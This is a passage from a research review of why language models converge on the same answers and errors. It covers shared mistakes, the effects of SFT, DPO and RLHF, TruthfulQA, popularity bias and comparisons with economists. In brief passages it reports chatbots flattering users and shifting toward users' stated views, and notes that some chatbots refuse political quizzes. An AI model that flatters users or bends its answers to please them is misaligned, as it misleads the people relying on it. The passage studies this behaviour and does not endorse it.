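The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause this agreement. Without it, oak still came first in 95% of the answers about trees. The limit did change the answers in some categories of names. For example, Picasso was the usual one-word answer for painters, but Vincent van Gogh usually came first in longer replies.

When models don't give the usual answer, they tend to give the same alternative. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Consulting a second or third model may therefore add little variety.

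Word frequency alone does not explain the models' favourites. Parikh checked how often each of the models' answers appears in a large body of text, and the top answer was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Choosing among the same candidates in proportion to their frequency would give the models' favourite an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%.

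This rules out the simplest version of the idea that models repeat what people write most often, but not a fairer version that counts only sentences in which someone gives an example of a vegetable. People write "potato" mostly in recipes and shopping lists, and "carrot" might be the more common example.

Parikh also compared the models with people, using published surveys from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed members of a category. In 18 of the 20 categories that the surveys shared with the census, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's first answers. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. When listing trees, 31% of people named oak first. When listing vegetables, 11% named tomato first, but tomato made up 0.2% of the models' answers.

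Parikh could compare the full distributions of model and human answers for 14 categories, counting each model once by its most frequent answer. The models' most common answer was also people's most common answer in only 5. So the models had converged, but usually on something other than the most popular human answer. The comparison is rough because the students were a narrow group and listed several examples instead of giving one. Also, the first tree that comes to mind is not a belief about what is true. Still, the result is some evidence against treating convergence among models as a sign that they have adopted majority opinion.

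Training done after the base model is built can change these results a great deal. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and its later V3.2 come from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. Step-by-step reasoning can also affect the results. Of 25 models that let users switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

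### Shared mistakes

Two models that are both usually right will often agree, so a study of convergence on popular errors should look at questions that both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, which covered 71 models and had four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

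Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

Random choice is a low baseline here, as unrelated prompts were for Jiang and colleagues. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to pick those. Comparing the models' answers with human answers to the same questions would show how much of the agreement is specific to models.

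Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60%, because the average may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic.

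When the 15 models voted, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. If the models erred independently and each were right 75% of the time, which is about the average here, a majority would be right roughly 98% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a wrong one.

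Manrique and colleagues describe the errors as shared misconceptions, but there are simpler explanations for some of the errors on the hardest questions. Two of the ten hardest depended on a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, another concerned a court ruling from after their training, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Three or fewer models answered correctly on only 27 of the 305 questions, so such flaws probably explain little of the overall agreement. Nobody asked Colombians the questions, so it is unknown whether they hold the same misconceptions.

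Shared mistakes matter for training when a language model replaces human raters. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company or family to grade other models' answers. These judges overrated weaker models because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they would have given it too. Training on these verdicts would reward the errors that the judge and the trained model already share.

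### Which stage narrows the answers

Early evidence pointed to RLHF as a cause of similar outputs. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and from prompt to prompt, but made no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions. Researchers often cite this result as proof that RLHF makes models repetitive, even though the effect depended on the task.

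*The Alignment Tax* attributes the loss of variety more firmly to preference optimisation. As Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise it, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserved variety, while DPO reduced it so much that for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common errors, the answers to each question formed a single semantic cluster.

Fortier and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the open Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts at every stage after pretraining, and measured similarity with the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. Parikh ran the 96 one-word prompts on nearly the same models, plus their base versions, and counted how often the answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models in the census.

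| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After final RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7B | Similarity of long answers | – | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo, 7B | One-word answers matching the favourite | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| OLMo, 32B | Similarity of long answers | – | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| OLMo, 32B | One-word answers matching the favourite | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Tülu, 8B | Similarity of long answers | – | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
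| Tülu, 8B | One-word answers matching the favourite | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Tülu, 70B | Similarity of long answers | – | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the OLMo models, similarity was already high after SFT and rose only slightly afterwards. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same ones that did so at the end of training (rank correlations between consecutive stages ran from 0.87 to 0.99 across the four models). Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages make answers more uniform overall without changing which prompts produce the most uniform ones.

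They describe the later increase as modest, which fits OLMo better than Tülu. Similarity rose by almost 0.1 in the two Tülu models at the DPO stage. The smaller model scored 0.71 after SFT, about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for answers with different ideas. Those answers came from other models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Tülu's answers may not have been unusually alike until DPO.

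Parikh found the largest jump at SFT in all three models. Part of that jump comes from learning to answer questions at all, since a base model only continues text and may respond to "Name a tree" with something other than a tree. To get around this, Parikh looked at the probabilities each base model assigned to the census's top answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT didn't raise that share, but in the larger OLMo model it shifted more of the probability onto the favourite.

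### Can fine-tuning introduce a new favourite?

These results leave open whether SFT creates the preference for certain answers or exposes one that pretraining had created. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the topics they tested or used the comparisons that later dominated. The model still showed clear favourites for most topics, such as rivers for time and photographs for nostalgia, so learning the format of an answer was enough to bring these preferences out.

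They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When it used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, its share stayed between 1% and 12%. A single food metaphor had no effect, but five to seven copies did, as the first section mentioned.

Fortier and colleagues' conclusion from this, that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, is too strong given their own repetition experiment. Real fine-tuning sets can also repeat a pattern far more than seven times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Repetition in fine-tuning data may also explain the popularity of "serendipity". When asked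 to pick a word, the 32B OLMo base model never produced it in 199 tries. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, including some in which a simulated tool returns a random word. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing those examples and retraining the model.

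In a separate experiment, Fortier and colleagues tested only base models. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's base model compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before that opening, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same phrase added, the OLMo and Qwen base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, respectively. The added phrase thus produced much of the narrowness of a finished assistant without any further training.

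The base model's answers depended heavily on the prompt, though. In another version, the researchers first showed Llama three example metaphors. When the examples were well known, 82% of its answers used a river. When they were less conventional, 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other comparisons. Base models may also have learned how an assistant answers from chatbot text in their training data, a possibility that Fortier and colleagues raise for Qwen. If so, the preferences of earlier raters could have reached the base model through that text.

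Fortier and colleagues also found that the most common answer sometimes differed between the base model, their fine-tuned version and Meta's finished one. Pretraining could therefore account for most of the narrowness in outputs, while later stages still determine which answer is most common.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people and find that not every model is too repetitive. They divide a model's collision probability by that of a human population answering the same question. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat each other, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much.

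They tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on people's real survey answers, and after about 3,000 examples every median was within 10% of 1. On programming problems, before the researchers' fine-tuning, two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and two Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning again brought all four closer to 1. The model-written programs only had to be readable as Python, while the human ones had been accepted as correct, so faulty programs may account for some of the extra variety.

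Skobelev and colleagues also explain why learning from a limited number of examples can err in either direction. Let p be the population's share for each answer and q the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. Averaged over repeated training runs, the gap in collision probability is

average of Σq² − Σp² = V + Σb² + 2Σp·b

V is the variance of q between runs, summed over the answers, and b is the average error in q. The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only raise the model's collision probability. The last term is negative when the model gives the common answers less often than the population does. Suppose 70% of a population says "wait 24 hours" and 30% says "report at once", and in every run the model gives each answer half the time. Then V is 0, Σb² is 0.08 and the last term is −0.16, so the model's collision probability is 0.50 instead of 0.58, which is 0.08 too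 low.

They prove that the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence from p to q, so a model that learns the population's answers well enough must also learn their variety. SFT therefore doesn't have to make a model repetitive if developers use enough examples from many people. But on a factual question, a model that matched this population perfectly would tell 70% of users to wait.

### Why the studies disagree about the stage

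The data used at each stage seems to affect variety as much as the method does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of OLMo 3 through training, testing 13 models on 15 tasks with four measures of variety. Two versions went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data, while the third skipped the first two stages. The same method affected variety differently depending on the data used before it. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the results, variety fell most at SFT in some versions and at DPO in others. A finding that either method reduces variety in one model may therefore not apply to another.

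The apparent effect of DPO also depends on the measure. In the 8B Tülu model, DPO raised the similarity of long answers from 0.71 to 0.80, but the share of one-word answers that matched the census favourite fell slightly, from 22% to 19%, and the spread of one-word answers hardly changed. One explanation is that DPO made the long answers more alike in style and layout but left the choice of content mostly unchanged. In the examples Fortier and colleagues print, Tülu answers a request for rainy-night music with a bare list of titles after SFT and with a description of each piece after DPO. But choosing a tree is a much narrower task than writing a product description, so DPO may also have narrowed the range of ideas in ways that one-word answers don't measure.

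A similarity threshold can make a small change look like a sudden collapse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of the 7B OLMo model's answers rose from 0.79 to 0.82 at DPO. A study that counted answers as the same above 0.80 could report a sudden collapse at that stage, while a study with a threshold of 0.70 might find that the collapse had already happened at SFT.

The question sets also differ. Infinity-Chat consists of prompts with many good answers, so repeated answers mean that other good answers are missing. Most factual questions have one correct answer. *The Alignment Tax* gives "What language does Cuba speak?" as an example of a question with a single cluster, and a model that always says Spanish has lost no useful variety. A high single-cluster rate on TruthfulQA could mean that training has made a model consistently right or consistently wrong.

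In the open models studied, preference optimisation was not always the main reason outputs were alike. Many of the answers the models favoured came from pretraining, and SFT often narrowed the range of outputs most. DPO sometimes narrowed it much further, as in Tülu's long answers, and sometimes only a little. None of these studies could track a current commercial model through its training stages, and commercial models may have had much heavier preference training.

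### Why agreement doesn't reveal its cause

Models may agree because the answer is true, because its wording is familiar, as typicality bias predicts, or because most people believe it. Everest made up 96% of the answers to a request for a mountain in the census, which could reflect its height, its fame or both. Comparing only wrong answers rules out truth as an explanation, provided the answer key is right, but tempting options, repeated text and popular misconceptions can still lead models to the same mistake.

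The measures of sameness also don't show which answer has become more common. Suppose a model starts by telling 60% of users the myth that they must wait 24 hours to report a missing person, and tells the other 40% to report at once. Training could raise the myth's share to 95% or lower it to 5%, and in both cases the collision probability would rise from 0.52 to about 0.91.

A model can repeat a popular belief more often while its answers become more varied. If its share of "wait" answers rises from 5% to 40%, its collision probability falls, so a study of homogenisation would record an improvement even though eight times as many users would hear the myth.

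## Whether defaults follow the public, experts or the text

To learn which answers models have settled on, researchers have to compare the models' defaults with an outside source, such as a survey of the public, a panel of experts or a count of how often each answer appears in the training text. The comparison is informative only where these sources disagree. To explain a default, a study also has to test the model before and after preference optimisation, but most available studies test only finished models.

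### TruthfulQA before and after preference training

The best-known test of popular errors is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading model. They wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (many people say you get arthritis). They tried their first questions on GPT-3, threw out most of those it reliably got right, and then wrote the remaining 380 without testing them.

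On TruthfulQA, the best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, and people 94%. Bigger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million parameters. The bigger models did better on ordinary trivia, so size wasn't making them worse at facts in general. Lin and colleagues called the errors imitative falsehoods. People write myths down, and a bigger model is better at predicting what people write. The GPT models in this comparison had no preference training, so ratings can't explain the myths they repeated.

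Later results count against the simplest version of the claim about popular beliefs. If raters pushed models towards misconceptions, TruthfulQA scores should have dropped once companies began training on ratings. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, reported that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results were equally strong on questions that had not been selected to make GPT-3 fail. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that the large improvement came after RLHF. Both papers compare models before and after training, but that training included supervised fine-tuning as well as ratings.

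The gain doesn't show that popularity had no effect. In the equation from the first section, an answer gains τ by being true and γ times its believed share by being popular. Training therefore changes the true answer's advantage over the myth by

τ − γ·(S_myth − S_true)

Suppose τ and γ are both 1. If 70% of people believe the myth and 30% the truth, the true answer still gains 0.6. If the shares are reversed, it gains 1.4. A benchmark score would rise in both cases, even though popularity reduces the gain in the first. So the GPT-4 result suggests that any pull towards popular errors was weaker than the pull towards the truth. To find out whether there was any such pull, OpenAI would have had to compare the gains on questions where different shares of people believe the myth. TruthfulQA doesn't include those shares and relies instead on its writers' own sense of what people get wrong.

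Some of the improvement may also have little to do with what raters believe. A base model could easily continue a question about cracking knuckles as if it were the start of a page of folklore. Fine-tuning teaches the model to continue it as a helpful reference work would. Developers can also write training examples about common misconceptions, which is sensible but makes the test less informative about how the model answers other questions.

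TruthfulQA is no longer very useful for comparing current models. Its questions and answers have been online since 2021, so newer models have probably been trained on them. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that, without using the question, a few simple rules could pick the right option almost 80% of the time in the multiple-choice version. A newer official version has two options per question to remove the clues those rules relied on.

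### Famous wrong answers

Lin and colleagues guessed which errors were popular, but Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured popularity in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They used the traffic to each option's Wikipedia page from 2015 to 2024, scaled so that the most visited option in each question scores 1. They took 12,210 factual questions, asked GPT-4o for 20 wrong answers to each, and built multiple-choice versions that differ only in how popular the wrong options are. In one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois (popularity 1.00) over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici (0.356).

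In the version meant to be hardest, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one. Abdallah and colleagues report that when models got such a question wrong despite having answered it correctly without options, they picked a more famous option 99.8% of the time. They also report that the correlation between being right and the fame of the chosen option averaged −0.86 across 22 open models on one of their four question sets. The design largely guarantees both figures. Any error has to go to a more famous option, and a model that guessed at random would have a correlation of about −0.75 if all the correct answers in the test were less famous than all the wrong ones.

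Accuracy is a fairer measure. If models tend to choose famous options, they should make more mistakes when the wrong options are famous than when Abdallah and colleagues pick them at random. The table gives the share of correct answers on the same 874 questions.

| Model | Wrong options picked at random | All wrong options more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
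| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% |

The four small models did no worse, and Gemma did better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names can be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well than an obscure but plausible one. That could hide a real tendency to choose famous names. The three larger commercial models lost 6 or 7 points, which looks like better evidence of that tendency, but their figures can't all be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly chose one of the two most famous options 50.5% of the time and the correct answer 58.7% of the time. The correct answer is never among the two most famous in this version, so the two shares should total no more than 100%, but they add up to 109%. Gemini's figures have the same problem.

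Another version gives a cleaner estimate. The correct option is "None of the above", and the three wrong options are one very famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time, the famous name 34% of the time, and the two obscure names 55% of the time, or about 27% each. So models that picked a name were somewhat more likely to pick the famous one than either obscure one, but this preference is much weaker than a correlation of −0.86 suggests. The famous names may also have been slightly better answers, since GPT-4o tended to rate more popular options as a little more plausible.

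Changing the prompt made little difference. Warning models that popular options might be wrong, or asking them to reason step by step, improved accuracy by at most 4 points in the version with famous wrong options. Giving Llama 3 ten worked examples raised its score from 45.5% to 47.5%. Abdallah and colleagues' correction, which marks options down according to their page views, raised it to 67.0%. But the least famous option is always correct in that version, so marking down famous options is bound to help. A rule that always chose the least famous option would score 100%.

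The study's one comparison relevant to preference training is between Mistral 7B and Zephyr, which its developers made by fine-tuning Mistral and then training it on preferences. Both models have a correlation of −0.87. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that RLHF doesn't help. It evidently didn't make matters worse either, but the study's design determines most of the correlation, so two models could differ quite a lot in their bias toward fame and still get similar values. Zephyr's preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than from people, so the comparison doesn't test the influence of human raters' beliefs.

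Page views measure how many people look something up, and plenty of people read about Marguerite of Valois without believing that she is the answer to any particular question. Page views are closer to a measure of how often a name appears in text. In all 22 models, names with more page views were also more probable as text, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the popularity judgements of OLMo models with counts from the corpus they were trained on, and its results point to pretraining. This is a serious rival to any explanation based on ratings, since a name that appears thousands of times in pretraining will be familiar to the model whatever raters do later. But the paper studies judgements of fame, and a model can rate a name as famous without giving it as the answer.

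### The wrong answers that students choose

For exam questions, researchers can see how many people chose each wrong answer. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. About 60% of the students' answers were correct. Liu and colleagues then gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

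When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. Students who also got the question wrong might be a better comparison. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their scoring, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the last. Of the students who got that question wrong, 46% (30/65) chose the most common wrong option. If real questions are similar, the models choose it slightly more often than those students do.

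The models' mistakes also became more like students' as the models improved. The smallest Qwen made 1,781 mistakes, 52% of which matched the most common student error, while the largest made 435, of which 59% matched. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong option. That would also help explain why accurate models share more errors with each other, as Kim and colleagues found.

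A model and a student can pick the same wrong option without the model having learned any belief from people. For example, both may forget to reverse an inequality when dividing by a negative number, and a good examiner will have included the answer that this mistake produces. One result that favours this explanation comes from Liu and colleagues, who hid the options and measured how probable each answer was as plain text. The models' top wrong answer then matched the students' only 39% to 44% of the time. If a model had absorbed a misconception from its training text, it should assign that answer a high probability even without the other options. But an answer's wording also affects its probability, so this measure is noisier than having the model choose from the listed options.

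Liu and colleagues tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions' probabilities for the wrong options generally matched students' choices more closely than the base models' did, most noticeably among the larger models. Unlike the before-and-after comparisons on TruthfulQA, this one fits the claim that later training brings models closer to popular errors. The support is weak, because Meta and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) tuned these models on example answers as well as preferences, and either could be responsible. Tuning may also just make a model better at answering multiple-choice questions, so that its probabilities depend more on the content of the options and less on the letters A to D. Students also often guess in exams, so their most common wrong answer isn't necessarily something they believe.

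### The argument that models spread expert opinion

Some writers think that language models pull people away from popular belief. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the essay's central claim that social media moved influence from experts to the masses, while language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. On this view, a model asked about missing persons repeats what police forces say, even if many people believe they must wait before reporting someone missing.

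Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's suggestion that language models bring people's pictures of reality closer together, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*. But according to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he also warns that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that a society whose members consult the same models might end up with less variety of thought.

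Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) argues that AI companies have an economic reason to spread accurate information, whereas social media companies profit from attention. That seems right for programming and law, where a customer soon discovers a wrong answer. It is less convincing for false beliefs that customers already hold. Someone who believes you must wait 24 hours to report a missing person, and hears it confirmed, has no reason to cancel a subscription. Users also gave good ratings to the 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered them.

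The most widely discussed evidence is an experiment with the most widely used chatbots, which John Burn-Murdoch reported in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026 in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss them repeatedly with simulated users. Half of the users came with no background information, so those conversations come closer to testing the default answer. Burn-Murdoch found that every chatbot nudged people away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism.

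James Rosen-Birch criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). The simulated users were language models, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's. That formula makes moderation nearly automatic, because any user more extreme than the chatbot moves towards the centre. On a scale from −10 to 10, a user at 9 who talks to a chatbot at −1 moves to 7, and a user at −9 moves to −7.4. The study's real finding is therefore where the chatbots stand, which is what matters for their defaults.

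Rosen-Birch also objects that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Burn-Murdoch says that the moderating effect remained when the chatbots knew the user's politics, but *AI Pandering* reports that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines. Its simulated users had political personas but never stated their ideology outright. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can move towards a hardliner's view and still be more moderate than the hardliner. If the chatbot moves from −1 to 4 to please a user at 9, the formula still takes the user down to 8. But this is user agreement, and it doesn't show what the same chatbots answer when they have no clues about who is asking.

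The bigger problem is that the *Financial Times* results fit defaults that follow the public as well as defaults that follow experts. A moderate position is close to the experts on some topics, but it is also close to the average voter. Similarly, if 20% of the public believe a conspiracy theory and 80% don't, a model that learned only from ordinary people's votes would reject it. Starting from an even chance, training on that 80/20 vote at an optimisation pressure of β = 3 leaves the model endorsing the theory about 1.5% of the time, so preference training on majority opinion would also produce the "almost never" result. Williams's thesis makes a different prediction from majority opinion only where most people disagree with the experts, as they may about missing persons. Burn-Murdoch also tested only finished chatbots, so even a clear result would not have shown what caused the defaults.

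### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared models with leading academic economists. The economists' answers came from a University of Chicago panel that has asked about policy since 2011, on a scale from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree". The study used 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions, and put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist, so the study tests whether models know what economists think more than whether they give those views by default.

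The models matched the panel's most common answer between 45% of the time (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash). The economists themselves matched it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that. A model that always gave the profession's standard view would also match the panel's most common answer more often than the economists did. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was within one step of the most common answer on 97% of the propositions.

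Models matched the economists less closely where the economists disagreed with each other. Models also did worse on recent propositions, but Gürdal and Torul show that this is mostly because recent propositions are more contested. Once they accounted for the spread of the economists' votes and the share who were uncertain, the time trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Each one-point rise in the standard deviation of the votes, on the five-point scale, was associated with an extra 0.43 points of error.

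Gürdal and Torul infer that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. But some of the drop in matches with the most common answer would occur even if a model knew as much as an economist, because when that answer has only 40% of the votes, a randomly chosen economist has a 40% chance of matching it. A contested question also has no agreed expert answer to follow, so a model prompted to answer as an Expert Economist has to pick a side.

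In 13 of the 15 models, answers were closer to those of market-oriented economists than to those of economists who favour more intervention, even on the same questions. Answers in 13 of the 15 were also slightly closer to those of Nobel laureates, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. So the models don't simply reproduce the average of the panel. The market-oriented lean also seems to conflict with Burn-Murdoch's finding that most chatbots nudge people to the centre-left, though he asked about politics generally and these questions covered only economics.

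The study doesn't compare the models' answers with the public's. If most Americans gave the same answers as the panel, a high match rate would be no evidence for Williams's view. Economists and voters often disagree on topics such as trade and rent control, so asking voters about the same 885 propositions would make the study a real test of that view. Gürdal and Torul also tested no base models, so their results don't show whether preference optimisation moved the models closer to economists or further away.

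### Where agreement with experts could come from

Pretraining is the obvious candidate, since academic and government sites are among its main sources. The advantage for Nobel laureates fits this, since other economists quote them constantly. If pretraining is the cause, models should also do worse on propositions that economists voted on after the models' training text ended. Gürdal and Torul checked this for two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 points at the cutoff, but Claude 3 Haiku's hardly changed. One positive result out of two is weak evidence, and the newer propositions may also have been more contested.

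Company policy can produce similar behaviour without any deference to experts. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The two models presumably learned from much of the same public text, so pretraining probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Google seems to have made a decision about political questions that OpenAI didn't. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. Refusing keeps a model away from conspiracy theories and extreme views without spreading expert opinion.

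Kate FitzGerald of the Queensland University of Technology found that older chatbots opposed conspiracy theories especially firmly when the theories had an element of racism or antisemitism. Experts reject many other conspiracy theories just as flatly, so following the evidence alone wouldn't explain the difference, but a company's worry about hateful output could. Company policy doesn't fully determine a model's defaults, though. The *Washington Post* found that even Grok and Arya, which their companies market as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not, so something in the text or the later training seems to push them that way.

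There is less evidence about preference training itself. Economists on the Chicago panel chose "Strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models only 0.1%, and Gürdal and Torul suspect that RLHF taught the models to hedge. They support this with a measure based on the models' written reasons, which often resembled reasons for a stronger vote. But they also ran every model at the setting that always returns its most probable answer. A model that gave "Agree" a 45% chance and "Strongly agree" 40% would answer "Agree" every time, so the 40% would never appear in the count. Sampling each model repeatedly would show whether this happened, and testing base models would show whether RLHF contributed to the low rate of "Strongly agree".

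The policies and the ratings are also hard to separate, because a company carries out its policy partly through preference optimisation. If it tells raters to check medical answers against official guidance, their choices will train the model towards expert opinion. Williams could be right about today's chatbots, and raters could still push models towards popular beliefs when nobody gives them a source to check.

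Later training may be able to move a model's default away from experts suddenly, though the evidence here is one pair of models. Grok 4.0 matched the economists' most common answer 59% of the time, but its successor, Grok 4.1, did so only 45% of the time. Grok 4.1 almost never said it was uncertain, and it disagreed with 44% of the propositions, while the economists disagreed in 12% of their responses. Gürdal and Torul think changes in alignment training are the likely reason, but they don't know what xAI changed. The company may have changed the ratings or the instructions to the people or models giving them, or it may have tried to make Grok more argumentative.

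## Question sets that separate popular from accurate

Researchers can test whether a model is following the evidence or the majority by comparing its answers to questions most people get right with its answers to questions most people get wrong. Each question needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on public opinion and a survey showing how many people believe each answer. The researchers then test the model just before and after preference optimisation.

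### The basic design

Suppose the majority is right on half the questions in a set and wrong on the other half, and each question has one true and one false answer. The accuracy figures in this table are invented.

| Accuracy | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-right questions | 80% | 92% |
| Majority-wrong questions | 50% | 48% |
| Average | 65% | 70% |
| Gap | 30 points | 44 points |

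A developer who looked only at the average would report a five-point improvement. But the whole gain comes from questions that most people answer correctly, and the model became slightly worse on the others. It gave the popular answer more often in both groups, rising from 80% to 92% on the questions most people answer correctly and from 50% to 52% on the others.

A set made only of questions about misconceptions would show only the fall from 50% to 48%. That could mean a weak pull towards popular beliefs, a small loss of knowledge with no such pull, or a strong pull that better knowledge almost cancelled out. TruthfulQA has this problem. If the set contained only questions that most people answer correctly, either better knowledge or a pull towards popular beliefs could explain the rise from 80% to 92%.

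It also helps to include false answers that few people believe. If a model's wrong answers about the world's population shift from 3 billion to over 10 billion during training, and a survey shows that far more people believe the higher figure, a general loss of knowledge does not explain the shift well.

### Surveys that supply believed shares

Science-knowledge surveys are a convenient source of questions. Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports on interviews with 34,207 people in the 27 EU countries and eight others in autumn 2024. Interviewers read out ten statements and asked whether each was true or false, with "don't know" as an option. These are the EU results for six of the statements.

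| Statement | Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years | True | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| The earliest humans lived alongside dinosaurs | False | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Natural cycles cause most climate change | False | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria | False | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves | False | 45% | 36% | 19% |
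| More than 10 billion people are alive now | False | 42% | 46% | 12% |

Of the ten statements, only the one about population got more wrong answers than right ones. It resembles the questions in misperception surveys, which are about the state of the world rather than science. Fewer than half of the respondents got the statement about lasers right, but more chose the true answer than the false one.

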